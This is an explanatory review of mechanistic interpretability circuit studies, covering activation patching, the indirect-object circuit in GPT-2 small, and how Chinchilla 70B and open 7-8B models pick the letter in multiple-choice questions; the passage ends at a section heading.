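# Circuits and mechanisms found in billion-parameter language models

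## What a circuit study is and why model size matters

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its parameters, the numerical weights that determine each step of the calculation. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters, and the larger models that followed have billions. Someone who has all of a model's weights therefore still knows very little about why it gives a particular answer.

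A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. A circuit study tries to find that subset and explain what each part does. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the field's aim to that of a programmer who turns a compiled binary back into readable source code. In practice, the behaviour has to be narrow enough for a researcher to write hundreds of similar prompts and score the answers automatically.

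### From a prompt to the next token

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary", as most readers would.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then keeps one such vector per token position and goes on adding to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP, so that in every layer

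stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

Written out over all layers, the final stream is the original token vector plus everything that any component has added along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field, treat this additivity as central to mechanistic work, and it is easy to see why: if a component's contribution is one term in a sum, a researcher can take that term out or swap it for another. (Transformers also rescale the stream at each layer. Most analyses treat the rescaling as a constant and ignore it.)

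An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It uses the stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including that one. The query represents what the head is looking for, the key what a position offers for matching, and the value what the head copies if the two match. The head multiplies the query with each key, divides by a constant, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" at the final "to" will copy information about "Mary" to that position.

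An MLP, the feed-forward block in each layer, processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. Researchers associate MLPs with transforming information and recalling facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about twenty times as probable.

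Heads can work in sequence because those in later layers read a stream to which earlier heads have already added. An early head can feed a later head's query. If the early head adds something to the stream at "to", the later head computes its query there from the altered stream, so its attention may shift from one name to the other although nothing has changed at the names. An early head can also feed a value. If it adds something at the second "John", a later head attending to that position copies the addition along with the rest. Keys work the same way. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model in 2021. The text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". One head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the query of a second head, the induction head, matches that record,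 and the head raises the logit of "urs".

### Patching, paths and ablation

Attention weights show where a head draws its information from, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether the answer depends on that information.

The basic tool is activation patching: replace a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, and measure how the answer changes. It takes three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for non-experts, lays out. The first run, on a source prompt, supplies the activations (the numbers that components output). The second shows how the model answers the target prompt undisturbed. The third repeats the target prompt with one activation overwritten by its counterpart from the source. The effect is then

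effect of a component = score in the normal run − score in the patched run,

where the score is usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". Head A is an attention head in a middle layer.

| Run (all figures invented) | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
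|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Clean prompt, head A's output from the corrupted run | 14.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted prompt, head A's output from the clean run | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |

Putting the corrupted output into the clean run lowers the score by 2.0, a third of the 6.0 difference between the two prompts. Putting the clean output into the corrupted run raises it by only 1.0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If heads A and B only work together, corrupting A alone does damage, but restoring A alone does little while B is still corrupted. If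 either head can substitute for the other, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one may have almost no effect.

Patching also detects only differences between the two prompts. Both prompts in the table call for a name, so patching misses a component that makes the model produce a name rather than, say, "the" if it behaves the same way on both. A different corrupted prompt would reveal different components. The results also depend on the choice of score. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas adding 2 to one logit can change its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

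Ordinary patching of head A affects every later component, so it measures A's total effect on the output, including the effect of everything A changes downstream. A's direct effect excludes those downstream changes. Path patching separates the two by restricting the patch to the connection between two chosen components. In the invented example, suppose only the final logits receive A's corrupted output and all other components run unchanged. The difference might then fall from 3.0 to 2.7, a direct effect of 0.3. Since the total effect is 2.0, A works mostly through other components. Further path patches, from A to the query or value of particular later heads, can show which ones.

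Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, with an average, or with its value on another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on a roughly constant part of the usual output, so removing it can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. Using an average over similar sentences keeps that constant part and removes only what varies from sentence to sentence.

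Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching, and the operation on the network is the same. Researchers who use the term, however, are usually testing a causal model, a small explicit algorithm with named variables that they propose as a description of what the network computes. They check that an intervention changes the network's answer in the same way as the causal model's. Suppose the causal model for the Mary sentence has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name occurs again, and answers with the other name. For the clean prompt, the variable is "second" and the answer is "Mary". In a different sentence, "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", the variable is "first". Researchers take the activations that supposedly hold the variable from this sentence and put them into the Mary sentence. With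 its variable set to "first", the causal model now gives "John". If the network also gives "John", the claim about the variable has passed a fairly demanding test. If the activations had carried the other sentence's answer instead, the network would have given "Tom".

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The Mary sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022), which set the pattern for most later work. It explained how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The study used sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which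 still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because the right name has to beat every other token.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They used path patching from each head to the output at the last position and found three heads in the late layers that push the output strongly towards the right name. These name mover heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on that name and copy whatever they attend to. When given a name, each ranks it among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

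The name mover heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four heads in earlier layers, which Wang and colleagues found by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. They call these S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. These heads attend from "to" to the second "John" and add a signal to the residual stream that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. The signal contains the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and position has the greater effect. This information reaches the S-inhibition heads through their values. It comes from duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition, and from induction heads, which detect the repetition with the help of previous token heads that feed their keys. Together, the heads in the circuit find the names, discard the one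 that occurs twice, and output the other.

Two other groups of heads fit this account less well. Two negative name movers consistently lower the correct name's score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The circuit includes eight of these backup name movers, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. It makes up 1.1% of the model's pairs of a head and a token position.

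Under this explanation, the model relies on spotting the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John in the same place did no harm. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without the circuit. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained, although ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

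### Measuring faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how the remainder performs. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, and studies measure it differently. One common form is a ratio:

faithfulness = accuracy of the circuit ÷ accuracy of the full model.

A model that answers 80% of prompts correctly and a circuit that manages 60% (invented figures again) give 75%. The other common form is a distance between the two output distributions, normally the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

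distance = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ),

where p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly, so lower is better. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, who used it on GPT-2 small, give 0.69 as the value for choosing at random between the two names.

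The two forms can give different results. A circuit may get as many prompts right as the model but fail on different ones, or assign its answers much lower probability, and the ratio will not show this. The divergence penalises every difference between the circuit's output and the model's, including differences that have little to do with the task.

Wang and colleagues used a variant of this ratio, with logit differences in place of accuracies. Their circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which gives a score of 87%. A high score of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, falling only 0.1 short. That circuit left out heads that the model falls back on, so removing the name movers from both makes the simple circuit collapse but not the model. Wang and colleagues therefore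 also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same removals. Their own circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets, where the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09.

The 87% also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes in procedure. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, which is arguably closer to what the circuit claims, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and the circuit reproduced many cases badly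 despite the good average. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. If the ablation uses zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas if it uses averages, the circuit only has to choose between names. That seems right, and it means that faithfulness percentages from different studies can't simply be compared. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem, and they put the share of behavioural variance that a circuit typically explains at 60 to 80%.

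### Why larger models might be different

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough to patch one by one and show the results on a single plot. Larger models have many more, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.87 million connections in CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion parameters. Testing connections individually requires a run of the model for each one, and each run uses far more compute than a run of GPT-2 small. Faster approximations estimate all the effects at once from gradients, but they can miss the interactions between components that make a circuit interesting.

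Circuit studies also take a lot of labour. Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand, designing a new experiment for each class of heads, and skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Automation helps more with locating components than with explaining what they do. Bhaskar and colleagues, who automated the search, note that a very sparse circuit in a large model can still have hundreds of connections and remains difficult to interpret fully.

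The mechanisms themselves also may not carry over to larger models. Small models lack many of the abilities that make large ones worth studying. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence about Mary and John, but it can't reliably answer exam questions or follow written instructions, so it has no circuits for those tasks to start from. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, the next model in the family. They again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the logits, but some of these did not attend to the two names, which suggested something more complicated than name movers. Newer models also have different components. In Llama 3, several heads share their keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through a selection of many smaller MLPs.

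Wang and colleagues compared their circuit to a model organism in biology, a species studied closely because researchers expect some of the findings to hold for other species. The comparison is reasonable, since transformers of all sizes share the residual stream and the division of labour between attention and MLPs, but only work on other models can show whether the findings hold there. Rai and colleagues explain that if circuits are universal, findings from small models transfer to large ones nobody has examined; otherwise, every model and task needs its own investigation. In June 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues cited two studies as signs of recent interest in models with many billions of parameters. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B picks the letter in a multiple-choice question, and Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which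 box.

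## How Chinchilla 70B picks the letter in a multiple-choice question

In July 2023, eight months after the indirect-object study, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same methods on Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small, and 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. The researchers wanted to know whether the methods would still pick out the few components behind a behaviour in a model that large. They also wanted to describe the information those components pass to each other precisely enough to predict what the circuit would do on unfamiliar prompts. Earlier work had mostly stopped at which components matter and how they connect.

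### Why the task needed a large model

Chinchilla answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 exam questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt began with a one-line description of a knowledgeable AI that answers questions on the topic. The question came next, then four options labelled (A) to (D) on separate lines, then "Answer: (". The prompt ended with an open bracket because, without it, Chinchilla spread its probability over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

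To answer correctly, a model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. Lieberum and colleagues compared these abilities in three sizes of Chinchilla, putting five solved examples before each question. They scored the models once on the letter and once on the text of the right option.

| Model | Accuracy scored by letter | Accuracy scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
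| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7B model does better than that when scored on the text but not when scored on the letter, which suggests that it has some of the knowledge but can't use it to pick the letter. A gap of six points is weak evidence, so Lieberum and colleagues also wrote questions that require no knowledge. In a typical one, the model must say which option corresponds to "concent", and one of the four word fragments listed is "concent". Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models' average loss (the negative log probability of the right letter) equalled ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the loss from giving each of the four letters equal probability. They used the prompt to narrow the answer to A, B, C or D, but not to choose among the four.

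Choosing a letter is not inherently hard for a small network. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data, and a later forum post, *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, reports that Llama 3.2-3B solves a very similar matching task. Within the Chinchilla family, though, the behaviour could be studied only in the largest model.

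The task also suited the methods because picking a letter works the same way whether the question is about accounting or biology, so researchers could hope to find a single procedure used across topics. Lieberum and colleagues studied only this step, not how Chinchilla works out the right answer. They used six topics on which the model does particularly well and dropped the five solved examples from the prompts.

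### Which components write the letter

Wang and colleagues had begun by path patching from each GPT-2 head to the output, one head at a time. Because the residual stream is a sum, there is a shortcut: anyone who has recorded a component's output can calculate its share of the logits without running the model again. For a component with output f(p) at the last token of prompt p, the contribution to the four letters is

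Δ(p) = (1 / RMS(p)) · W · f(p),

where W is the part of the output matrix that produces the logits of A, B, C and D, and RMS(p) is the root mean square of the final stream, by which Chinchilla divides the stream before computing logits. The net direct effect on the right letter is then

net effect = Δ for the right letter − average of Δ over A, B, C and D.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of C, the right answer, and 0.2 to each of the others (invented numbers). The average is 0.4, so the head's net effect on C is 0.6. Because the average is subtracted, a component that raises all four logits equally scores zero, and the search misses it even though it helps make the model answer with a letter at all. Lieberum and colleagues found several such components while exploring but left them out because they wanted to know how the model picks one letter over another.

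The calculation treats RMS(p) as fixed, although in principle every component affects it. The last layers mostly determine its value, so the approximation should be good for earlier components and less reliable for the last layers. With this approximation, one run per prompt is enough to calculate the direct effects of all 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs.

Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had fairly large direct effects and many had small ones. Lieberum and colleagues kept the top 45, which account for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. This sum leaves out components that consistently lower the right letter's logit. The 45 consist of 32 attention heads, or 0.6% of all heads, and 13 MLPs. Most of these MLPs strongly raise the logits of one or two letters when those are right, and do little, or even some harm, when another letter is right.

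To check the list, they took pairs of prompts with different right answers. They ran the model on one prompt and overwrote the outputs of all 45 components with their values from the other. If the components carry the choice of letter, the model should now give the other prompt's answer. It usually did, and the patch recovered most of the accuracy and loss that Chinchilla achieves when it answers the other prompt directly.

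Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of patching denoising. It shows that the 45 components are close to sufficient for transferring an answer from one prompt to another, but it can't show that they are the whole circuit. An answer computed earlier in the model has to pass through some set of late components to reach the output, so patching that set will work even if the rest of the circuit is unknown. Lieberum and colleagues therefore describe what they found as a cross-section of the circuit, near its end.

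### What the heads attend to

Lieberum and colleagues looked at where each of the 32 heads attends from the last token of the prompt. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head may put most of its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero and so copy almost nothing. The heads fell into four rough groups, with some borderline cases.

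Correct letter heads attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. The head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), is one of these. Uniform heads spread their attention over all four letters. Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever option is right. Amplification heads come late in the network and attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. Their name reflects a guess, based on their position and attention pattern, that they strengthen an answer already in the residual stream.

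The single letter heads are odd, because a head that attends to B on every prompt gets little information about whether B is right. Several of them together might still produce the right answer, with each slightly boosting its own letter under the right conditions, but nobody tested this. These heads and the specialised MLPs suggest that Chinchilla's good score comes partly from components that follow a general rule and partly from letter-specific ones. Lieberum and colleagues mostly studied the correct letter heads, which look like the core of the general rule.

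These heads attend to the letters rather than the text of the options. This rules out one plausible mechanism, in which the model copies each letter forward to the text of its option, finds the right text, and reads the letter off there, much as an induction head would. Information in a transformer flows only forwards, so the residual stream at "(C" contains nothing about the text of option C, which comes after it. The simplest explanation is that the model has already chosen an option by the last token, and the head's query uses that choice to retrieve the matching letter from the list.

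Lieberum and colleagues point out that a head could pick the right letter even if its query contained nothing about which option is right, because the stream at a letter can contain information about the options before it. The head could give no attention to letters after the right answer and, among the rest, give more attention to letters with more wrong answers before them. If C is right, A has no wrong answers before it, B has one and C has two, so C gets the most attention. D gets none because it comes after the right answer. One head, L30 H45, may do something like this.

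### From the option's text to its letter

If the query does carry the choice, one or more earlier components must put it there. Lieberum and colleagues looked for these components by path patching. For each component, they changed only what it passes from the last token to the correct letter heads' queries, and recorded how much those heads then attended to the right letter.

Six heads had the strongest effects. Three of them, L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, attend from the last token of the prompt to the last tokens of the correct option's text. Sometimes a content gatherer divides its attention between two options, as one would expect if the model had not settled on one. The other three, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and resemble the amplification heads. They may clean up or strengthen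 the content gatherers' output, though this is speculation.

L24 H18 shows why total effects are worth measuring as well as direct ones. It contributes rather little to the logits directly, but the correct letter heads depend on it, so patching it changes the answer more than its direct effect would suggest.

The correct letter heads also need a signal to copy. Lieberum and colleagues calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended fully to a given letter position, using the residual stream at successive depths. The signal for the letter grows steadily across layers. Nearly all of it comes from MLPs at the letter positions, mostly after layer 15. These MLPs contribute the same amount whether or not their letter is the correct answer. The contribution is spread across many MLPs, and different correct letter heads rely on somewhat different ones.

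Suppose the question is what the capital of Peru is, and the options are (A) Quito, (B) Bogotá, (C) Lima and (D) Caracas. As the model processes the list, MLPs at each letter position build up a signal for that letter in a form that later heads can copy. At the final bracket, content gatherers attend to "Lima" and write information about that option into the stream. The correct letter heads compute their queries from this stream, match the third letter and attend to "C". Their values carry the letter to the last position, where it raises the logit of "C", and amplification heads may then strengthen it further.

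Lieberum and colleagues draw a similar diagram, in which some of the connections are hypotheses. Path patching gives good evidence for the link from content gatherers to correct letter heads, but the only evidence for the role of the amplification heads is their attention patterns. On the synthetic word-matching questions, the researchers found largely the same components, including the same correct letter heads. This is evidence that the circuit selects letters in general and depends little on the subject matter of MMLU. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found the same order in two newer open models, which select an option before they link it to a letter.

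### Compressing queries and keys to three dimensions

The study had shown that the query of a correct letter head identifies an option and that the head finds the matching letter, but not yet how the query identifies the option. The query might specify it as "the letter C", "the third item in the list", "the token at position 110", or some mixture of these.

Queries and keys in Chinchilla are vectors of 128 numbers, too many to inspect directly. Lieberum and colleagues collected them for each correct letter head on 1,024 prompts, taking the keys at the four letter positions and the query at the last token. They split each vector into its average over the whole dataset and the remainder that varies:

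q = q_avg + q_var and k = k_avg + k_var.

The attention score, which depends on the product of query and key, then has four terms:

q · k = q_avg · k_avg + q_var · k_avg + q_avg · k_var + q_var · k_var.

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't favour one of them. The third could, if the keys marked the right answer and every query matched that mark. In practice, only the last term carried significant information about which letter was right. This bears on the loophole described above, because a head that got its answer from the keys alone would use the third term. For the correct letter heads, at least, the choice comes from the query. These heads attend almost only to letters, so the constant part of the query probably distinguishes letters from other tokens.

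Next, they took the varying parts of the queries and keys together and applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variance, depending on the head. For the values, three captured 80 to 90%.

Compression can preserve most of the variance and still lose something important, so the researchers tested the compressed heads in two ways. First, they used compressed queries, keys and values, which made no substantial difference to the heads' direct effects. Second, they patched attention patterns from one prompt into another. Patterns computed from compressed queries and keys changed the answer as much as patterns computed from the full vectors, so the other 125 dimensions hardly matter for this distribution of prompts.

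In the three remaining dimensions, the keys of L40 H62 form four tight clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each right answer point towards the corresponding cluster but scatter much more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the keys stay the same whichever option is right, while the scatter of the queries reflects how uncertain the model is about the answer. However, at least two of the letters overlap noticeably in every correct letter head.

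Finding three dimensions is less informative than it may seem, because four cluster centres that average to zero can't span more than three dimensions in any model, and subtracting the average guarantees that the key clusters average to zero. The same caution applies to *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which reports a tetrahedron in the outputs of a head in Llama 3 on other four-option questions. The informative result in Chinchilla is that the head works just as well using only those three dimensions.

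### Testing the "Nth item in a list" explanation

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in the list. A query would then represent a position, such as "third item", and the key at each letter would represent that letter's position. To test this, they changed the prompts while keeping the order of the options. They used the three directions found on the ordinary prompts to compress queries and keys from the altered prompts, then patched in the resulting attention. If the directions encode place in a list, the patch should still work.

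| Altered prompt | Result with the three original directions |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between options instead of newlines | Little change |
| No opening line about a knowledgeable AI | Little change |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The heads seem to contribute nothing |

Recovering the loss here means bringing the model's performance on the patched answer closer to its performance on an undisturbed prompt. The result for random letters is the most informative, because the directions worked only partly when the options were labelled O, E, B and P. They should have been useless there if they encoded only the identity of the letters A to D, and should have worked just as well as before if they encoded only place in a list.

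On prompts with new labels, the queries and keys of L40 H62 still point in roughly their original directions. The keys line up closely with the original clusters, and the queries usually have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But the vectors are shorter, especially for numbers. This makes the differences between attention scores smaller, so the head distinguishes less sharply between the right label and the others. Some information about the order of the list therefore survives the change of labels, but in a weaker form.

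The number test is harder to interpret. Chinchilla does the task poorly with numbers as labels even without any intervention, so there was little performance for the heads to explain. The researchers also had to change the prompt's format and closing words, because "(1)" would have become a single token, and had to count several tokens as correct answers. In a few informal checks, the values at the numbers looked intact but the heads barely attended to them, which suggests that the failure is in the matching between query and key.

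The results partly rule out the possibility that the query encodes an absolute position in the prompt, such as "token at position 110". The two prompts in each pair usually differed in length, so the third option was at a different position in each. A query for a fixed position would have directed attention to the wrong token, yet attention carried over well from one prompt to the other.

Part of the remaining ambiguity may come from the training data. Lists labelled A, B, C, D are far more common than lists labelled O, E, B, P, and if the second option is nearly always B, a model gains nothing by representing "second" and "B" separately. Someone who worked on the project made this point in the discussion under Nanda's forum post, also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which announced the paper. Another reply there suggests that the model would benefit from using several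 clues at once, such as the place in the list, the letter itself and the number of wrong answers so far, in which case there is no single feature to find.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write the correct letter heads as a short program. It compares the number of the right item with the number of each item in the list, picks the best match, reads the token there, and raises that token's logit. They acknowledge that this is only a first approximation. The program implies that a head works equally well with A, B, C, D and 1, 2, 3, 4, but it doesn't. The program also can't be used to predict what would happen with a mixed list such as 1, 2, C, D, where the lengths of the vectors matter as well as their directions. Adding such details would turn the program back into the linear algebra it was supposed to replace. The researchers conclude that code-like descriptions may be enough for a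 rough account of a whole circuit, but that a detailed account of a head probably has to be written in terms of vectors.

### Results that did not fit

Lieberum and colleagues chose the 45 components by their direct effects, so the list may include some whose contributions later components cancel. They planned to remove these by measuring each component's total effect with activation patching, but gave up the idea because the results were confusing.

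A component's total effect only loosely matched its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for the difference. Later parts of the model may reduce confidence in an answer that has become too strong. Mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects, or the fixed RMS may distort the direct effects. Backup behaviour like that seen in GPT-2 small may also explain the gap. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation between attention layers in *The Hydra Effect* the same month.

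Effects also varied widely from prompt to prompt. L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a sizeable effect on some questions. The strangest results came from prompts whose right answer was B. Patching a component's output from one of these prompts into another should raise the logit of B relative to the other letters, but for almost all of the 45 components, it lowered B's relative logit. The researchers don't know why, and the result fits poorly with the fairly simple explanation of the correct letter heads.

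This weakens some claims more than others. Patching all 45 components together recovers most of the performance, so the set as a whole is clearly responsible for the choice of letter. The evidence for any individual component is weaker unless other experiments support it, as path patching and the compression tests do for L24 H18 and the correct letter heads.

Much of the upstream circuit is also unknown. Nobody has worked out how an option's meaning collects at its last tokens, where the content gatherers pick it up, or how the content gatherers come to attend to the right option. The second gap is large because answering a question is mostly a matter of choosing the right option. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that a content gatherer's query contains a compressed form of the question and matches whichever option resembles it most, but they didn't test this. It is also unclear whether the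 MLPs that supply letter identity to the values also supply it to the keys.

Finally, the findings about these heads come only from multiple-choice prompts. The heads may do other things on ordinary text, which contains so few multiple-choice questions that a head is unlikely to be used only for them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, a comparable head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. None of the texts on which that head was most active was a multiple-choice question, and it seemed to have a more general role in repeating relevant material from earlier in the text. It is unknown whether L40 H62 has a similar wider role.

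### In what sense the methods scaled

Whether circuit analysis scales, the question in the paper's title, depends on the part of the analysis. Finding the output components scaled well. The direct-effect calculation takes one run per prompt regardless of the number of heads, and it narrowed 5,200 components to 45 that could be patched simultaneously with good results. Attention patterns were as readable as in GPT-2 small, and the correct letter heads clearly resemble that model's name mover heads.

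The human effort scaled less well. Nanda, a co-author who was not among the main contributors, describes the project as a manual slog of many months and a "massive infra pain", meaning that the software for intervening on such a large model was hard to build. The project uncovered only the last steps of one circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues had traced the indirect-object circuit back to the heads that first detect the repeated name.

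AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an opinion piece against the whole field, cites the Chinchilla study as evidence. It argues that the approach looks impractical because a single task took months of work, and that the explanation must be partial because the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The first criticism is fair, and Lieberum and colleagues themselves call for more automation. The second is only half right. Ordinary format changes, such as new separators or a missing opening line, made little difference. The explanation broke down when the labels changed, a more specific failure that researchers can investigate next.

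The study can't show whether the model's size caused the untidy result, because the smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task and so have no circuit to compare with the large one. Nanda guesses that features are about this messy at every scale. If so, researchers can study the mess in small models, where experiments are much faster. The study left him somewhat more optimistic about such work.

Outside researchers couldn't check the findings on Chinchilla itself because DeepMind never released its weights. The closest substitute so far is the forum post on Llama 3, which applied the direct-effect method to models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. It found heads that attend to the correct letter, to a single letter, or to the last few tokens.

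## How open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions

A year after the Chinchilla study, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (July 2024) asked the same question about models whose weights anyone can download. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* covers the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with detailed analysis of one model from each. Olmo 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both have 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers with 12 heads per layer. Most of the published numbers are for Olmo.

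### Separating knowledge from format

Wiegreffe and colleagues used 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. A wrong answer on either can come from missing knowledge or from a failure to match the right answer to its letter. They added a third task, Copying Colors from Context, in which the prompt states the answer. A typical question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. Without the options, every model named the right colour every time, so any mistake in the multiple-choice version must come from the format.

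Each question appears in 12 prompts, which combine four positions for the right answer with three sets of labels: the letters A, B, C, D; the random letters Q, Z, R, X; and the numbers 1 to 4. A model that always answers "A" therefore scores only 25% on the four prompts labelled A to D. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour questions but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, so their errors on those two benchmarks come mostly from the difficulty of the questions.

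The three models chosen for analysis averaged more than 20 points above chance on every task. Qwen did so even though Chinchilla 7B, which has nearly five times as many parameters, had scored at chance on a similar matching task, so size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model can do this.

### Reading intermediate layers and patching between prompts

The first method, vocabulary projection, is also known as the logit lens. A model normally multiplies only the final residual stream by its output matrix, but the stream has the same length after every layer, so researchers can do the multiplication early:

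scores after layer n = output matrix × normalised stream after layer n.

The result shows which token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The same calculation on the output of a single head or MLP approximates the direct effects that Lieberum and colleagues measured in Chinchilla. However, it involves no intervention, and it can miss information that the model stores in a form the output matrix doesn't pick up, so the model may already have chosen a letter even if none stands out after layer 15.

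Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching on two versions of a question that the model answers correctly, one with the right answer at A and the other with it at B. They ran the first version and replaced the residual stream at the last token, after one layer, with the residual stream from the second version. They repeated this for every layer and recorded when the answer changed from A to B. The residual stream accumulates the output of every layer so far, so patching it late enough will always change the answer, and the informative layer is the first one where it does. They then patched the attention and MLP outputs separately, and finally individual attention heads.

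### Where Olmo settles on a letter

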